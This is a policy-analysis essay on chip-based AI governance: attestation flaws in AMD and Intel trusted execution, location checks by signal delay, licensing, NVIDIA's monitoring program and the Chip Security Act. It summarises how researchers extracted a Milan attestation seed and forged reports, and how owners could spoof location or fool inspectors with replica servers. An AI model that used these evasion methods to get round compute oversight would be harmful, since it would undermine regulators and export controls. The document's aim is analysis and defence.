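*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that physical guards would not have stopped. It targets AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) CPUs, the first generation to offer SEV-SNP, the protection that the H100 needs from an AMD CPU. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace the firmware in the server's flash memory, which an operator can do through the management controller. AMD's threat model is supposed to cover such a malicious host.

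AMD derives a Milan CPU's attestation key from a secret seed in the chip and the version of its firmware:

attestation key = function of (secret seed, firmware version).

The function works in one direction, so old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version, and someone who breaks an old version should be unable to pose as a fully updated machine. Shen and Qin used a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code to run their own code on the CPU's security processor, and then extracted the seed. With the seed they could compute the key for any version and sign matching reports. They tested only one model, the EPYC 7413, and did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

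AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. It states that the attack is impossible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. This helps a machine that stays on newer firmware, but Shen and Qin explain that the start-up code, which nobody can update, does not prevent a downgrade to an old version. Attestation would normally reveal the downgrade, but an owner with the seed can also forge the version number.

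AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the seed extraction because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. That answer is weak when the attacker is the owner, who can restore the flaw by reinstalling old firmware. A verifier that needs protection from the owner should probably stop accepting any reports from Milan processors.

### What updates can fix

Some of these weaknesses are in software or firmware that the vendors can replace, while others are in the silicon:

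| Weakness | Remedy | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed metadata and timing on the H100 | Driver and firmware changes | Reported to NVIDIA, no fix publicly confirmed |
| GPU report not tied to a virtual machine | Protocol change | Available in at least one design |
| Deterministic memory encryption | New CPU hardware | None for current CPUs |
| Milan's extractable seed | New CPU hardware | None for existing chips |

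Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed metadata and making the GSP's response times independent of transfer size. Neither change appears to need a new chip.

Firmware updates can fix even serious flaws, as AMD's record shows. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack on EPYC CPUs that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and let it forge attestation reports. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the company has released or plans firmware mitigations for the affected Zen 5 products. AMD sometimes also patches flaws it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it issued firmware updates for a separate attack that requires physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model.

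*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that partly remedies the missing link between GPU and virtual machine by placing the NVIDIA report inside the data that the Intel CPU signs. Nobody can then swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the signature. This works only while the CPU's key is safe, because an owner with a stolen Intel key can sign a new package around any GPU report. A better GPU report would not fully solve the problem either, because the customer's code and data pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU.

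Memory encryption is the hardest part to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a CPU after sale, cannot change the encryption engine. An older Intel TEE for consumer chips varied the encryption on every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

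The vendors' customers are instead trying to establish who has custody of a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organization signs a certificate for each CPU it houses, and the verifier checks that the attestation comes from one of those CPUs. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel CPUs. Intel offers its own ownership certificates, and AMD can tie an attestation key to a particular cloud provider. On AMD's Milan CPUs, however, the security of those keys depends on the keys that Shen and Qin broke.

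All of these certificates are trustworthy only if the organization that issues them is honest and guards its machines well. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own servers. A bank renting from a large cloud provider can accept those assumptions, but a regulator that suspects the organization cannot. An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead, since any organization can use Sakurai's scheme, but it would itself then have to control physical access to the machines.

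## The case for building AI governance on these features

The best-known proposal for governing AI through its chips, *Secure, Governable Chips*, appeared in January 2024, about a month before the H100's confidential mode left early access. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that much of the necessary technology was already on the market. AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA all sold chips with many of the needed features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

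CNAS wanted to add a hardened security module to every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and that the chip had a current operating license, if the rules required one. If either check failed, the module would disable the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build this, and expected protection against tampering to be the hardest part. Governments would also need to track who owns AI chips and carry out some inspections.

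Gabriel Kulp of RAND, a US research organization, led work on governance through AI hardware in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) then surveyed chip features that help someone check or enforce a rule about where or how an owner uses the chip. These include location checks, verifiable reports on training, limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and licenses. The survey drew on a workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers.

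These proposals depend on four premises:

1. The chips can already prove their identity and refuse firmware that their maker has not signed.
2. A chip can measure or enforce the things a regulator cares about.
3. The mechanism keeps working when the chip's owner tries to defeat it.
4. Owners will run it.

### Identity and firmware

The H100's fused key and secure boot bring it close to what CNAS assumed. But CNAS wanted security updates to be mandatory, and an H100 will run old signed firmware unless NVIDIA has revoked it. Many H100s in ordinary use probably also can't prove their identity, because attestation appears to need confidential computing, which operators can leave off.

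### Checking where a chip is

CNAS distinguishes "verification", where a chip's user makes claims that someone else can check, from "operating licenses", which can stop the chip from running. Location verification falls in the first category and is the mechanism closest to practical use.

GPS would be the obvious tool, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative measures delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

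maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed of light.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid signed reply after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers and the responding device is within 1,500 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. The same delay measured from Hanoi would not rule it out, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, which would shrink the radius to 1,000 kilometers, but a verifier can use that figure only if it knows the owner has no faster route.

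*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can add delay to a reply but cannot remove it, so timing can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. The time the chip takes to sign also widens the circle within which it could be. The bound applies to whatever device holds the key, so if an owner managed to extract a chip's key, an ordinary computer in a permitted country could answer while the chip worked somewhere else.

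The bound also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia over the internet would go undetected, because the chips are where they should be. Congress is considering a separate bill on remote access for that reason.

Location accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a B200 to within 79 kilometers in an area with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 kilometers where the nearest usable landmark was farther away. The tests identified each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of NVIDIA's keys. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*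 (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart.

Cost does not look like a serious obstacle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks.

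Analysts disagree more about how much the checks would achieve. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, although they concede that the method reveals little about chips in shipping or storage. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is less favorable. It concludes that location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

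CSET's judgment seems more accurate, because a smuggler can keep a chip from responding. The regulator then can't tell whether the chip was smuggled or is broken, switched off or in a warehouse. If 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips stopped responding in a month, someone would have to investigate 1,000 cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and having a certified third party run the servers. Both groups want inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

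### Checking what a chip has computed

For rules on AI development, unlike export rules, where a chip is matters less than how it is used. CNAS suggests that a developer could prove how much computation a training run used, or which dataset it used. On an H100, most of this evidence would have to come from software in the confidential virtual machine, not from the GPU. A program that the verifier had already examined could hash the training data as it read them, count the operations, and put the results into a report that the CPU signs.

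Scale makes this much harder. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, such a run takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> GPU-seconds,

or about 32,000 H100s working for three months. With eight GPUs to a virtual machine, the regulator would receive evidence from some 4,000 virtual machines and would have to establish that they took part in the same run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help show which of them are connected. The H100's eight-GPU mode leaves those links unencrypted.

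Even complete reports would cover only the machines that the owner chose to declare. A developer could report one run honestly and conduct another on GPUs with confidential computing off. That is probably why the near-term checks on use in Avellar and Grunewald do not rely on the chip. One would compare a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and the other would audit how much computing capacity cloud providers give their customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the first as low and the second as medium.

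### Licenses and off-switches

Under offline licensing, the chip itself would enforce the rule. The manufacturer or a regulator would sign a license for one chip, valid for a limited time or amount of work. The chip would check the signature, track its use, and stop or slow down once the license ran out. The licensing is called "offline" because the chip would not need a constant internet connection. To prevent an owner from using the same license forever, the chip would need a trustworthy clock or a counter that nobody can turn back.

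The H100 runs only signed firmware, which is the closest it comes to such a check. CNAS thought that NVIDIA and other firms could deliver an early version of licensing through a firmware update to exported chips. However, an H100's owner could try to avoid the update by staying on older firmware. The proposed security module was meant to prevent this.

| Mechanism | Effect | What the H100 offers | What is missing |
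|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reports | A signed reply to a fresh number | Landmark servers, and attestation in ordinary use |
| Training record | Reports | Attested firmware, beside a CPU that can vouch for software | Trusted counting software, and proof of which servers worked together |
| Limit on cluster size | Refuses | A firewall that can block neighboring GPUs | A setting that the owner cannot change |
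| Operating license | Refuses | Rejection of unsigned firmware | A license check, a secure clock or counter, and forced updates |

A mistaken license check also does more harm than a mistaken location check, because it stops a customer's data center rather than wasting some of an investigator's time. A strict license might even shut down repaired GPUs that fail attestation for innocent reasons.

### Owners who want to cheat

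CNAS acknowledged that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The later attacks on Intel and AMD CPUs confirmed this, and they cost far less than a well-resourced attacker could spend. So the premise that the mechanism resists its owner is false for today's hardware, at least for any claim that depends on the CPU. The remaining question is whether a weaker form of resistance would be enough.

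CNAS distinguishes three settings by how willing a chip's owner is to cheat. Roughly speaking, owners in a minimally adversarial setting have little interest in cheating, those in a covertly adversarial setting would cheat if they could hide it, and those in an openly adversarial setting do not mind getting caught. A large American cloud company probably belongs in the first group and a smuggling network's front company in the second. A state that has decided to break a treaty could end up in the third.

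CNAS argues that chips may not need to be tamper-proof if their owners fear discovery. A tamper-evident chip can still be broken into, but the attack leaves a permanent mark that periodic inspections can find. This is a more realistic goal than resisting every attack, and CNAS treats it as the next step after firmware changes. But tamper-evident seals would have to cover the whole server, not just the GPU. The device in the TEE.fail attack sat in a memory slot on the CPU's side, and an owner could presumably remove it before an inspection.

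Inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly replaced equipment that had already left with non-working replica servers that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

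Attestation could help an inspector detect replicas. The inspector could send each machine a fresh number to sign, which a replica cannot do, and compare the device identifier in the reply with the sales records. The inspector would have to control the connection, or the operator could pass the request to a real GPU elsewhere. Combining attestation with a physical visit seems a sounder use of the existing features than relying on remote reports alone, because each covers a weakness of the other.

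Openly adversarial owners are hard to govern because they can destroy chips to learn how they work and refuse inspectors entry. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against attackers up to and including states, and list tamper resistance as an open research problem. Governance should not rely heavily on any current mechanism against such owners.

### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

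Until recently, owners decided whether to use any of these features. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centers. PC Gamer, relaying Reuters, described optional software that customers installed themselves, which used the GPUs' confidential computing capabilities and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers to estimate which country a chip was in.

NVIDIA offers free monitoring software, which it promotes mainly as a way to find faults and idle machines. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server collects data on temperature, power, errors and use. The program cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public. Once a day, or on request, it also obtains a signed report from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service. This attestation feature works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper.

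Pressure to join then increased. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to enroll in a monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. NVIDIA said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

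That number is small compared with NVIDIA's own cloud fleet, which runs to hundreds of thousands. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, did not list the chips covered, and did not explain what happens to companies that refuse. A further weakness for the H100 is that, without attestation, an auditor would apparently depend on reports from a program on the owner's server, which an owner in control of the server could alter.

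Still, the announcement changes the argument about whether owners will take part, because a seller with NVIDIA's market position can make monitoring a condition of supply without waiting for a law. NVIDIA has less leverage over buyers who already have the chips or bought them from smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require that exported chips be "secured by a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of illegal diversion. The requirement would also apply when a company re-exports a chip or transfers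 it within a foreign country, so it would seem not to cover an H100 that stays with its present owner abroad.

The bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes physical measures such as periodic on-site audits, so the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals as three options. The company attestations are written assurances, unrelated to a GPU's signed report. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the law without using the H100's security features. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to move equipment.

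The bill has not become law, but its chances have improved. Supporters want to attach it to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. In November 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and, citing Bloomberg, expects the text within days.

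The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

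Foster's account is secondhand, but NVIDIA's decision to require location checks from some customers makes it hard to argue that checking location is infeasible. The objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against an owner who is trying to cheat, because nobody has publicly shown that location checks meet that standard.

### Kill switches and Chinese suspicion

NVIDIA's public opposition has concentrated on kill switches, which the bill does not require. Its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The supporters are right about the bill as written, since a delay measurement cannot turn a chip off.

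NVIDIA's commercial worry is more reasonable. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over its H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". NVIDIA denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors. A year later, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), Beijing also denounced the plan to put the chip bills into the defense act. If foreign buyers come to distrust American chips, some may turn to Huawei, even though its products lag behind.

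The public evidence does not show that the H100 has an off-switch, but American analysts have openly proposed adding one. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discusses locking or slowing chips in restricted places as a future possibility. CNAS recommends building the mechanisms in early and notes that governments don't have to use them immediately. Foster plans another bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. A buyer in China could accept that today's tool only reports a chip's location and still expect a later firmware update to do more.

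CNAS proposes incentives for both chipmakers and their customers. The Commerce Department could promise chipmakers easier access to export markets if they add specified security features, and customers in countries that now face restrictions might then be able to buy better chips. This could persuade a Malaysian data center that wants American hardware and has no activity to conceal, but it is less likely to persuade a government that sees the chipmaker and the US government as adversaries.
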